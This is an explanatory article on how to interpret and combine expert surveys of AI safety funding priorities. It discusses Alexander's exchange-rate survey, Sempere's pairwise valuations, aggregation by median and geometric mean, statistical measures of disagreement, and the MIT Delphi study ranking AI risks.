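Funders can compare exchange rates with costs, which they can't do with ranks. Suppose experts rank founding a $3 million think tank above training one more researcher for $25,000. The ranking alone doesn't help a funder choose between them, because $3 million would train 120 researchers. If the experts add that the think tank is worth 60 researchers, the funder should pay for the training, at least until suitable trainees run out.

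### Prices in alignment researchers

Scott Alexander collected such rates in 2024, when he was making AI safety grants. In *Open Thread 343* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he invited readers who knew about AI grantmaking, alignment or policy to take a survey of about 15 minutes. Sixty-one people answered. He disqualified 11, mostly for failing a question that tested whether they understood the instructions, and kept 50.

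*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* used a typical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS as its unit, because a dollar could mean different things to people who manage very different sums. But one of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with good values, so researchers could still be converted into money. The median answer valued that $1 million at eight researchers, or $125,000 each. The paper warns that this median came from a wide range of estimates and that there were reasons not to trust it.

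Commenters worked out ratios between the medians, which imply these values:

| Good | Value in researchers | At $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| A typical AI policy specialist | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| A good video explainer | 2 | $250,000 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| An extraordinary policy specialist | 15 | $1.9 million |
| A big AI company's approach to safety, improved by 5 percentage points | 20 | $2.5 million |
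| US AI policy, improved by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |

Alexander tried separating people with policy experience from those with technical experience, and giving more weight to respondents he trusted. Neither changed the answers enough to interest him. With only 50 respondents, he could have missed small or moderate differences, and both groups were readers of the same blog.

The commenter who spoke for MATS compared the price of a researcher, which Alexander had rounded to $100,000, with the cost of training one. The price was four or five times what MATS would spend to add one person to a cohort, so the programme looks like good value on these figures. That probably remains true even if the extra person is worth somewhat less than a typical graduate. The commenter would have lowered the estimate to three or four times the cost only if that person were worth less than 80 per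 cent of a typical graduate. They added that mentors considered the latest cohort, the largest so far, the most skilled.

The cost figure is a bigger problem because most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading about alignment or taking part in the community, and much of what supports them costs money. It wasn't clear whether respondents were valuing a whole new researcher or only the last stage of that person's training. If they meant the whole researcher, and producing one costs $100,000 in total, the apparent bargain disappears.

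The exchange rate between money and people has probably also changed since 2024. Total funding has grown quickly, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few for the field's needs. With grantmakers this busy, another million dollars should do less good than before, which would raise the exchange rate above $125,000 per researcher.

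### The dispute over US policy

The low value respondents placed on US policy drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter found it implausible that a 5 per cent improvement in that policy was worth only 13 technical academics, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. The commenter thought respondents greatly overrated the alignment community relative to the government.

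Someone who mostly agreed offered the counterargument that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so a grantmaker with $8 million might be able to improve policy by 5 per cent. If so, respondents would be right to value the $8 million and the 5 per cent improvement equally, however important policy is. But to match what the median respondent expected from a good grantmaker, a think tank with a $5 million grant would have to improve US policy by about three percentage points, which is a lot for one organisation.

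Another commenter thought the main problem was the unclear definition of "5%". They had first read it as a 5 per cent increase in the government's competence on existential risk from AI, which they thought was close to zero, so even a few good videos might achieve more. The survey's instructions described a shift in the range of possible US policies, with the middle of the range moving from what the respondent considered the 50th percentile of outcomes to the 55th. After seeing this definition, the commenter still leaned towards the videos because they saw little difference between outcomes at those two percentiles.

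The definition makes the low value look even stranger. If policy quality follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile is a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation. A full standard deviation would move policy from the 50th to about the 84th percentile. If the smaller shift is worth 65 researchers, the larger one is worth around 520, or $65 million. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than five times that amount to technical AI safety and related work in 2025. The more likely explanation is that few respondents worked through what the percentiles meant, though they may have thought that US policy had little influence on how AI turns out.

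Some goods were hard to compare simply because the people they described differed so much in qualifications or impact. One commenter thought one of the survey's policy specialists was far less qualified than the typical technical researcher and the other far more qualified. They would have traded more than ten of the junior specialists for one person who had worked in government long enough to know how it operates. The commenter also said that the best person fitting the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher might have over 10,000 times the impact of the worst. The value a respondent put on such a researcher would then depend mostly on whom they had in mind.

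Another commenter reanalysed the raw answers, leaving out two questions that had no answers from many early respondents because Alexander added them partway through. One of these was about big companies' approach to safety, so its value is based on fewer people's answers than most. The remaining answers formed three clusters, roughly outreach, technical work, and policy and think tanks. People who put a high value on one good in a cluster tended to value the others in it highly too.

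The commenter took this as a sign that respondents had meant something by their answers, though not that the answers were right. Patterns like this can arise by accident when every answer is a ratio with the same unit. Someone who thinks little of MATS graduates will say that everything else is worth many of them, which makes unrelated goods seem connected. *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei, 2023) recounts Karl Pearson's 1897 warning about such correlations. But a shared unit would tie all the goods together, so it doesn't explain why they split into three clusters.

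### Sempere's paired comparisons

Alexander's respondents compared every good with the same unit. In pairwise comparison, respondents instead compare the goods with each other, two at a time. According to *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (2025), people generally judge better this way than when they rate items one at a time, but comparing every pair takes a lot of time. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, and the 105 research areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would make 5,460.

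*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) tried the method on six researchers connected to effective altruism. Each spent one or two hours valuing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding text of information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs with a sorting procedure, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

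Sempere gave one paper a value of 1 and linked every other work to it through chains of comparisons. If work B is worth 5 times as much as work N, and N is worth 4 times as much as the reference paper, then B has a value of 20. In Sempere's example, another chain gives B a value of 60, and a direct comparison gives 25. The geometric mean of the three values (the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25) is about 31.

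The sorting procedure kept each person's ranking consistent, but their estimates of relative value could still conflict. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech, who was taking particular care to be consistent, gave one ratio as 10 in one place and implied that it was 50,000 in another.

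Such mismatches don't make the answers useless, because a statistician can treat them as noise around a stable opinion. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, did this by taking logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

log(answer for A compared with B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

Moss then estimated the values by linear regression. For five of the researchers, the standard deviation of the errors was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech it was 2.22, a factor of about nine, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four of Leech's comparisons. Moss advises respondents not to try to be consistent, because that makes each answer depend on the ones before it.

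The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, making the best work about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Leech's spanned 12.6, a factor of about four trillion. In a comment, Leech defended gaps of this size by comparing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a short wiki article. Leech guessed that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points, which multiplies to a factor of 100 billion. If each of these guesses were ten times too high, the result would be a thousand times too high.

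Linch Zhang, another participant, doubted that he had much intuition to offer. He argued that most of the impact of research depends on whether something quite specific happened, such as a funder making a better decision because of a report, and that few people know such things without looking into them. Zhang valued one of his own essays more highly than other participants did, but his value for another of his pieces was at the low end.

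### Valuing grants, then talking about them

Later that year, Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers, at least four of them from the earlier experiment, to value nine grants. The grants were old enough for some of their results to be known. Participants estimated how much good each grant had done compared with what would have happened without it, giving 90 per cent confidence ranges instead of single numbers.

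Five of them did this in two ways. They compared pairs of grants in the app, and they built a tree in which they compared each grant with a similar reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 19 of 45 cases, the ranges a person gave for the same grant using the two methods didn't overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must be wrong, so at least 19 of the 90 ranges, or 21 per cent, missed the true value, whereas well-calibrated 90 per cent ranges would miss it only about 10 per cent of the time.

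Participants then looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess. One participant assigned 71 per cent of the nine grants' total value to research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times the share of the next grant. About a month after the first estimates, most of the group spent an hour discussing their disagreements and revised their answers.

The revised answers were much closer together. Sempere pointed out that all six ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, but they shared only the values between 48 and 54, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100. One range, from 0.1 to 1,000, was wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Sempere considered the convergence a weak sign of accuracy, since participants might have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. He suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently.

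The exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommends spending longer and writing out how a grant is supposed to reduce risk. His example, for the Oxford group, assumes a 12 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind builds it. It also assumes that the group's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. Sempere calculates that this would reduce existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.16 points; he seems to have multiplied by the initial 50 per cent as well. Readers can catch this error because he wrote out the steps, whereas they could not check a bare judgement that one grant was worth 3.3 times another.

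### How averages distort ratios

Combining several people's exchange rates is harder than it looks. If three respondents each compare A with B and B with C, multiplying each person's two answers gives that person's value for A in units of C.

| Respondent | A in units of B | B in units of C | A in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 10 | 1 | 10 |
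| Median | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An analyst with only the medians would conclude that A is worth 2 × 2 = 4 units of C, although two of the three respondents think it is worth 10. The commenters who compared Alexander's medians risked this error, as does anyone who multiplies the median answer, 65 researchers, by $125,000 and concludes that respondents valued better US policy at $8.1 million. It would be safer to calculate each respondent's dollar figure from the raw data and then take the median.

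The arithmetic mean of respondents' exchange rates can favor either good, depending on which one is used as the unit. If one respondent thinks a unit of A is worth 10 units of B and another thinks it is worth a tenth of a unit, the mean is 5.05, and A looks about five times as valuable as B. If the survey had asked for the value of B in units of A, the same respondents would have answered 1/10 and 10. The mean would again be 5.05, but B would look about five times as valuable as A. The geometric mean, √(10 × 1/10), is 1 in both cases.

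Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a proof by János Aczél and Thomas Saaty that supports the geometric mean. It is the only average that meets three conditions: swapping the two goods inverts the group's answer; when everyone gives the same ratio, the group's answer is that ratio; and when everyone judges one ratio to be t times as large as another, the group's answer is also t times as large. Geometric means can also be multiplied along a chain. In the table, the geometric mean is about 2.7 for each of the two steps, and their product is about 7.4, which matches the geometric mean for A in units of C.

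But a single extreme answer can dominate a geometric mean. In Forman and Peniwati's example, two people think B is twice as valuable as A, and a third thinks A is 99 times as valuable as B. The geometric mean makes A 2.9 times as valuable as B, while the median would make B twice as valuable as A, which matches the majority's view.

Deep Funding uses jurors' comparisons to divide real money between open-source projects that support the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) covers 611 of these comparisons. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, jurors disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other jurors' answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, a result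 the juror could not have predicted.

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a version of the geometric mean that gives less weight to people whose answers are far from everyone else's. This would limit the effect of a careless answer of 999. But in AI safety, the outlier may be the one person who knows that a project failed, so a surveyor should ask for their reasons before giving their answer less weight.

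A geometric mean doesn't work with negative numbers, so it can't handle an intervention that might do harm. Sempere reports that this "wrought havoc" with his totals when some participants judged that certain grants had negative value. Alexander's unit has a similar weakness, because a respondent who thought that extra alignment researchers made no difference, or sped up dangerous AI, couldn't sensibly use them to measure the value of anything else.

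The geometric mean is also not always what a funder needs. Suppose two equally credible experts agree that a researcher does 1 unit of good but disagree about whether a think tank does 10 units or 0.1. The think tank does 5.05 units on average, so the funder should prefer it at the same price. Now suppose they agree that the think tank does 1 unit but disagree about whether the researcher does 10 or 0.1. The funder should then prefer the researcher. In both cases, one expert's exchange rate is 10 researchers per think tank and the other's is 1/10, so the geometric mean values the two equally.

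A surveyor needs at least one estimate in an absolute unit to tell these cases apart. Sempere asked some participants for such an estimate, and one guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03 per cent.

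## How far respondents to one survey agree

Two experts who answer 5 and 1 have an average of 3, and so do two experts who both answer 3. A funder interpreting an average needs to consider three things that can make it unreliable. Respondents may disagree with each other. The average may differ from the whole field's because only some experts took part, which is called sampling error. Each respondent may also be unsure of their own answer.

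People often confuse disagreement among experts with sampling error or with each expert's own uncertainty, although the three call for different remedies. Recruiting more respondents reduces sampling error but not disagreement. If a field is evenly split, a survey of 10,000 people will only measure the split more precisely. Experts can also agree perfectly while all being unsure, for example if each gives a disaster a 50 per cent chance.

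### Variance and hidden camps

The usual measure of disagreement is the variance, which is the sum of the squared differences between each answer and the mean, divided by the number of answers minus one. Answers of 3, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0, and answers of 1, 3 and 5 have a variance of 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

O'Brien and colleagues published variances for the five research areas with the most agreement and the ten with the most disagreement, averaging the variances of importance and tractability for each area. Respondents agreed most about finding hidden capabilities, with an average variance of 0.29, and least about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, with 2.80. The average for analyzing features and circuits inside a network was 2.56.

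Every answer is a whole number from 1 to 5, so the mean, the variance and the number of raters are often enough to work out how many raters gave each answer. The published figures for these questions fit only the following counts.

| Area and question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities, importance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 4.38 | 0.38 |
| Hidden capabilities, tractability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
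| Verifiable architectures, tractability | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.97 |

Raters were split on the tractability of verifiable architectures. Five of the 12 strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant advances, and three strongly disagreed. The mean rating, 3.33, corresponds to mild agreement, a view that few raters held.

Feature and circuit analysis has a mean importance of 3.43 from seven raters. Two sets of answers fit the figures, and neither includes a neutral answer: 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5. Most of the raters therefore thought the area important and a minority thought it close to useless, although a funder could easily take its rank of 60th to mean that experts found it mediocre. A funder with good reason to trust the majority could reasonably support it.

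### How much agreement the scale forces

The five areas with the lowest variance all rank among the top 15. O'Brien and colleagues count only four, but either count suggests that experts agree most about the most promising work. Part of this agreement comes from the scale, because an area can average 5, the maximum, only if everyone answers 5, which makes the variance zero.

The limit for any other mean follows from the fact that no answer x can be below 1 or above 5. The product (5 − x)(x − 1) is therefore never negative, which means that x² is at most 6x − 5. Averaging over all respondents, the mean of the squares is at most 6m − 5, where m is the mean answer. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so it can't exceed

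6m − 5 − m² = (5 − m)(m − 1)

It reaches this cap only if everyone answers 1 or 5. At a mean of 3 the cap is 4, at 4 it is 3, and at 4.75 it is about 0.94. (This version divides by the number of answers. Dividing by one less, as O'Brien and colleagues did, raises the cap slightly in small samples.)

| Area | Published variance | Highest possible | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden capabilities | 0.29 | 2.4 | 12% |
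| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 | 4.6 | 56% |
| Verifiable architectures | 2.80 | 3.8 | 73% |

Verifiable architectures had almost ten times the variance of hidden capabilities, and about six times as large a share of the maximum possible variance. The cap therefore explains some of the difference but not most of it. Comparing data-centre security with evaluation methodology avoids this problem because both had a mean importance of 4.14. Their variances were 2.14 and 0.44, respectively.

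In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues also report "strong expert consensus" on independent tests for dangerous capabilities. The published variances only weakly support this. Every area on the two lists had at least five raters, so the researchers seem to have left out areas with fewer. The tests for weapons, cyber and deception skills had three or four raters each, and none appears on either list.

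### Agreement about order

Two experts can give quite different scores and still rank the options identically, because one of them is simply more generous. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings alone. For two people who rank n options without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

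Kendall's W extends the idea to a whole group. Suppose three people rank four options.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If all three had agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12. If their rankings had cancelled out, all four totals would have been 7.5. W measures where the actual totals fall between these extremes. Their squared distances from 7.5 add up to 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5, against 45 under perfect agreement, so W = 5/45 = 0.11. The general formula, with S for the sum of squared distances and m for the number of people, is

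W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Ana and Ben differ only in the order of their two favourites, although a W of 0.11 suggests almost complete disagreement among the three respondents. The rank correlation between Ana and Ben is 0.8, and without Cleo, W would be 0.9. Cleo's correlation is −1 with Ana and −0.8 with Ben. W depends only on the average of the three correlations, here −1/3, so it can't show that two respondents nearly agree and the third opposes them. The totals put the options in Ben's order, so they don't show Cleo's ranking either.

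W would be 0 if respondents split into two equally large camps with opposite rankings, and close to 0 if a large number of respondents had unrelated opinions. A funder should treat these two cases very differently, because in the first it may be possible to find out what divides the camps. A surveyor can tell the cases apart by publishing the correlation between each pair of respondents, or at least by checking whether respondents fall into groups.

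How to interpret W also depends on the number of respondents, m. If their rankings are unrelated, W averages 1/m, which is 0.33 for three people and 0.02 for 50. A W of 0.3 would therefore be no evidence of agreement among three people, but clear evidence of it among 50.

Another practical drawback of W is that everyone must rank the same options. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated about ten areas each, mostly in different fields, so nobody can calculate W for the whole list. Respondents can also agree about order without agreeing about size, as Sempere's first experiment showed.

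### What three or four raters can show

The third-ranked area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, tests of whether models scheme or deceive, had a mean importance of 4.75 and a mean tractability of 4.25, with four raters each. Its promise score was 20.2. To estimate the sampling error, assume that the answers to each question have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that errors in the two means are independent. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, so each mean has a standard error of 0.5/√4 = 0.25. For the product of the two means, it is approximately

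√((4.25 × 0.25)² + (4.75 × 0.25)²) = 1.59

In a large sample, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. With only four raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the multiplier rises to 3.18. The interval is therefore 20.2 ± 5. Its lower end, 15.2, is the score of the area in 27th place. Using 1.96 would have given ± 3.1, which understates the uncertainty.

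The assumed standard deviation of 0.5 is correct for the mean of 4.75, which only the answers 5, 5, 5 and 4 produce, but it may be too low for the mean of 4.25. That mean could come from 4, 4, 4 and 5, which also have a standard deviation of 0.5, or from 3, 4, 5 and 5, which would widen the interval to about ± 8. The interval would also be wider if raters who considered the area more important tended to consider it more tractable too. If different people had answered the two questions, a smaller multiplier would be justified and the interval would shrink to about ± 4.

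Having more raters reduces the uncertainty a great deal when they agree. Finding hidden capabilities had 16 raters for each question, and the same calculation gives it a score of 18.6 ± 1.7, though that range still includes the scores of every area from second place to 16th. Feature and circuit analysis had six or seven raters who disagreed sharply, and its score is roughly 10.9 ± 7, which spans the list from the bottom to about tenth place. Each area's *rank* is even more uncertain than its score, because the scores of the areas around it are uncertain too.

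Areas with few ratings also tend to end up at the extremes of a ranking, because an average of three answers varies more by chance than an average of 15. Eight of the 76 areas had only three ratings for importance. Three of them ranked in the top 12 and the other five in the bottom nine. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, since four of the five low-ranked areas came from the category on the theory of deep learning, where the same three people may have rated everything. But the pattern is a good reason to collect more ratings for the areas at both ends before acting on their ranks.

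All these intervals assume a random sample of experts, so they leave out any bias from non-response.

### Three rounds on 24 risks

A surveyor who finds disagreement can let the experts respond to it. In a Delphi study, each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then shares everyone's answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts may revise their own. Researchers at RAND developed the method in the 1950s. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Most Delphi studies aim for consensus, but a variant called the policy Delphi aims to explore conflicting views.

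In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method to compare 24 risks. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, and the number who did so ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

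MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran the study, asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was over the next five years. According to the group's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts divided 100 points between the levels. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

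Dividing points among severity levels lets an expert express uncertainty, which a single rating from 1 to 5 does not. The researchers then multiplied each level's number by its chance and added up the results to get an expected severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm (level 1), 30 per cent of minor (level 2), 30 per cent of substantial (level 3), 15 per cent of severe (level 4) and 5 per cent of catastrophic (level 5). Its expected severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

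The heatmap shows the average allocation across experts, which doesn't separate uncertainty from disagreement. Suppose the members of one panel agree completely but are unsure, so each puts 50 points on minor harm and 50 on severe harm. In another panel, the members are certain but disagree, with half putting all 100 points on minor harm and half putting all 100 on severe harm. The average allocation is 50/50 in both panels. A reader would have to see how much individual experts' allocations differ to tell the panels apart.

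These are the five risks with the highest expected severity if companies and governments carry on as they are.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
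| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The expected severities of the top five differ by only 0.05, so their order means little. Their chances of catastrophe differ more, because expected severity gives little weight to the worst outcomes. It counts catastrophic harm as only five times negligible harm, although catastrophic harm is at least ten million times as large on the study's financial scale.

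### The spread that remained

The intervals in the table describe sampling error in the mean, so they would be narrow in a large panel even if its members disagreed widely. But an interval's width and the number of answers together give a rough estimate of the disagreement. About 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities. With that many answers, an interval almost 10 percentage points wide implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of around 25 points, which is larger than the mean.

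Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread like this usually means that many people gave low figures and some gave very high ones. For instance, if four fifths of the experts had said 9 per cent and the rest 71.5 per cent, the mean would be 21.5 per cent, the standard deviation 25 points and the median 9 per cent. The study's headline result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, is based on means. Some of the 18 might fall below 10 per cent if the researchers used medians. Saeri and colleagues confirm that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and more so for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI.

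Some of this disagreement was about what the question meant rather than about AI. One commenter reasoned that AI-assisted fraud already costs more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and therefore counts as catastrophic. Another, writing about toxic content, thought a catastrophe would require something like widespread institutional collapse. A third calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would reach the threshold even if society were flourishing. Someone else asked whether to count all harm from AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. Saeri and colleagues expected the rounds to clear up such misunderstandings, but experts were still raising these issues in the second round or later.

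The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the most popular choice was only about twice as common as chance. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for expected severity, possibly because only specialists had rated its severity.

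Saeri and colleagues set a formal test of consensus for two other questions: how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. At least 90 per cent of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50 per cent.) Experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable".

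Some of this agreement also comes from the scale itself. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the experts answered 5, which is most of what the second condition requires. With a median of 3, fewer than half may have answered 3. If 30 per cent answered 2, 40 per cent answered 3 and 30 per cent answered 4, the group would fail the test even though everyone was within a point of the median.

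### What the mitigation scenario measures

Experts rated severity twice, once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Under the second assumption, the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent.

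| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% |

Expected severity fell with mitigation for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and each drop was statistically significant. The test compared each expert's answers with and without mitigation, so it could show agreement about the effect of mitigation despite the wide spread in severity ratings. Experts tended to agree that mitigation would make a risk less dangerous, even when they disagreed about how dangerous it was.

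Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the size of each drop as a measure of tractability, because risks that start higher have more room to fall. Proportional changes partly account for this. The chance of catastrophe fell by nearly 60 per cent for competition and about 40 per cent for centralisation of power, so room to fall is probably not the only reason for the differences. But the researchers suggest that mitigation may already be under way for some risks, and their design can't separate that from tractability.

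The scenario gives a value for one bundle of measures, and each expert had to imagine what was in it. The researchers kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget or policy. One expert's bundle for dangerous capabilities included controls on computing power and compulsory tests before deployment. Another, thinking about misaligned AI, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A third assumed the measures would target safety, not competition, and so expected them to do little about centralisation of power. Comparing the drops for two risks may therefore mean comparing two different policies.

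The study therefore ranks risks, not interventions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work, which ones anyone should adopt, or what they would cost. In MIT's public summary, experts "point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination, but the researchers inferred these conclusions from the ratings. They suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are, which would be much closer to what a funder needs.

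### Learning or conformity

Experts' answers in a Delphi study can converge because the experts learn from each other or because they don't like to stand out. Saeri and colleagues write that the method reduces conformity and the influence of status. Anonymity should make it easier to contradict an eminent colleague. But the experts in this study saw charts of everyone's answers before each revision, so they still knew when they were in a minority.

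The paper reports no figures for how much ratings changed between rounds or whether the spread narrowed. It includes only the experts' comments, some of which describe real learning. One expert raised a rating for competition after others' comments persuaded them that it could cause severe harm by encouraging people to cut corners on safety. Another moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to problems between interacting AI systems, citing specific reasons such as tutoring programs that repeat each other's errors.

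Other experts kept disagreeing with the majority. One continued to rate governments and regulators as minimally responsible for addressing AI-enabled fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Another saw that most of the panel had given low ratings for vulnerability to overreliance on AI, and raised their own rating in response.

These comments show that some experts learned and some resisted, but not how many conformed. The researchers selected three to five comments for each risk, partly for their distinct reasoning, and someone who simply moves towards the median has little to write. Experts also saw the comments beneath an AI-generated summary, whose emphasis could have influenced them. One expert wrote a long rebuttal of an argument highlighted in the summary.

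Even a measured narrowing of the spread would need careful interpretation. Fifty-eight experts did not complete all three rounds, and if people with unusual views drop out more often, the rest will appear to converge without anyone changing their mind. People who carelessly choose an extreme answer will also tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whether or not they have seen other people's answers. However, the questionnaire could have reduced any narrowing, because it filled in each expert's previous answers automatically and someone short of time could leave them unchanged.

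A surveyor could separate these effects by randomly dividing the panel into three groups. One would see only the charts, another only the comments, and the third would answer again without seeing either. If the charts changed people's answers as much as the comments did, people would be responding to numbers and not to arguments. It can be reasonable to change your mind on learning that a hundred informed people disagree with you, so this result wouldn't prove conformity.

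Agreement among respondents is a reason to trust an answer only to the extent that they reached it independently. After the first round of a Delphi study, they have all seen the same charts and comments, so a hundred matching answers may be much weaker evidence than a hundred separate opinions. The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent answers, so intervals calculated from the final round can be too narrow. A Delphi study should publish its first-round results beside its final ones so that readers can see what experts thought on their own and how the exchange changed their answers.

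## Whether different surveys agree, and why experts differ

No two of these surveys used the same list of options, so comparing them requires matching items by hand. The comparison below also includes *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published by the research organisation FAR AI. Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them which research direction would reduce existential risk most. He also asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to explain how it did so.

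| Option | Survey and date of answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Should companies do this? | 2nd of 50 |
| | McLean's interviews, 2023–24 | Which research reduces existential risk most? | Named by 4 of 17 |
| | O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | Importance × what $10 million would achieve | 2nd, 3rd and 5th of 76 |
| | Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | How effective is this against catastrophic risk? | 1st (testing of all kinds) |
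| Interpretability | McLean's interviews, 2023–24 | Which research reduces existential risk most? | Named by 6 of 17, with 2 against |
| | O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | Importance × what $10 million would achieve | 13th to 60th of 76 |
| Confidential computing | O'Brien and colleagues, 2024–25 | Importance alone | Joint 7th of 76 |
| | | Importance × what $10 million would achieve | 23rd of 76 |
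| | Gekker and colleagues, 2026 agenda | Importance alone | 4th of 68 |
| | | Importance ÷ effort and existing work | Last of the 20 with published scores |
| Technical work as a whole | McLean's interviews, 2023–24 | What prevented the catastrophe? | Named by 8 of 17, the most common answer |
| | Summit survey, 2026 | Which sub-fields most need significantly more resources? | 10th of 14 |
| International coordination | Summit survey, 2026 | Which sub-fields most need significantly more resources? | US-China relations in the top four |
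| | Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | How effective is this against catastrophic risk? | Last |

No single figure can show how far the surveys agree, because a rank correlation requires a set of options that both groups rated, and no such set exists. The surveys by O'Brien and colleagues and by Gekker and colleagues come closest, because both scored importance separately and both covered security. Of Gekker and colleagues' 20 security projects with published scores, six have a rough counterpart among O'Brien and colleagues' research areas.

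| Security project (importance, −10 to 100) | Closest research area (importance, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.0) | Monitoring AI agents (4.67) |
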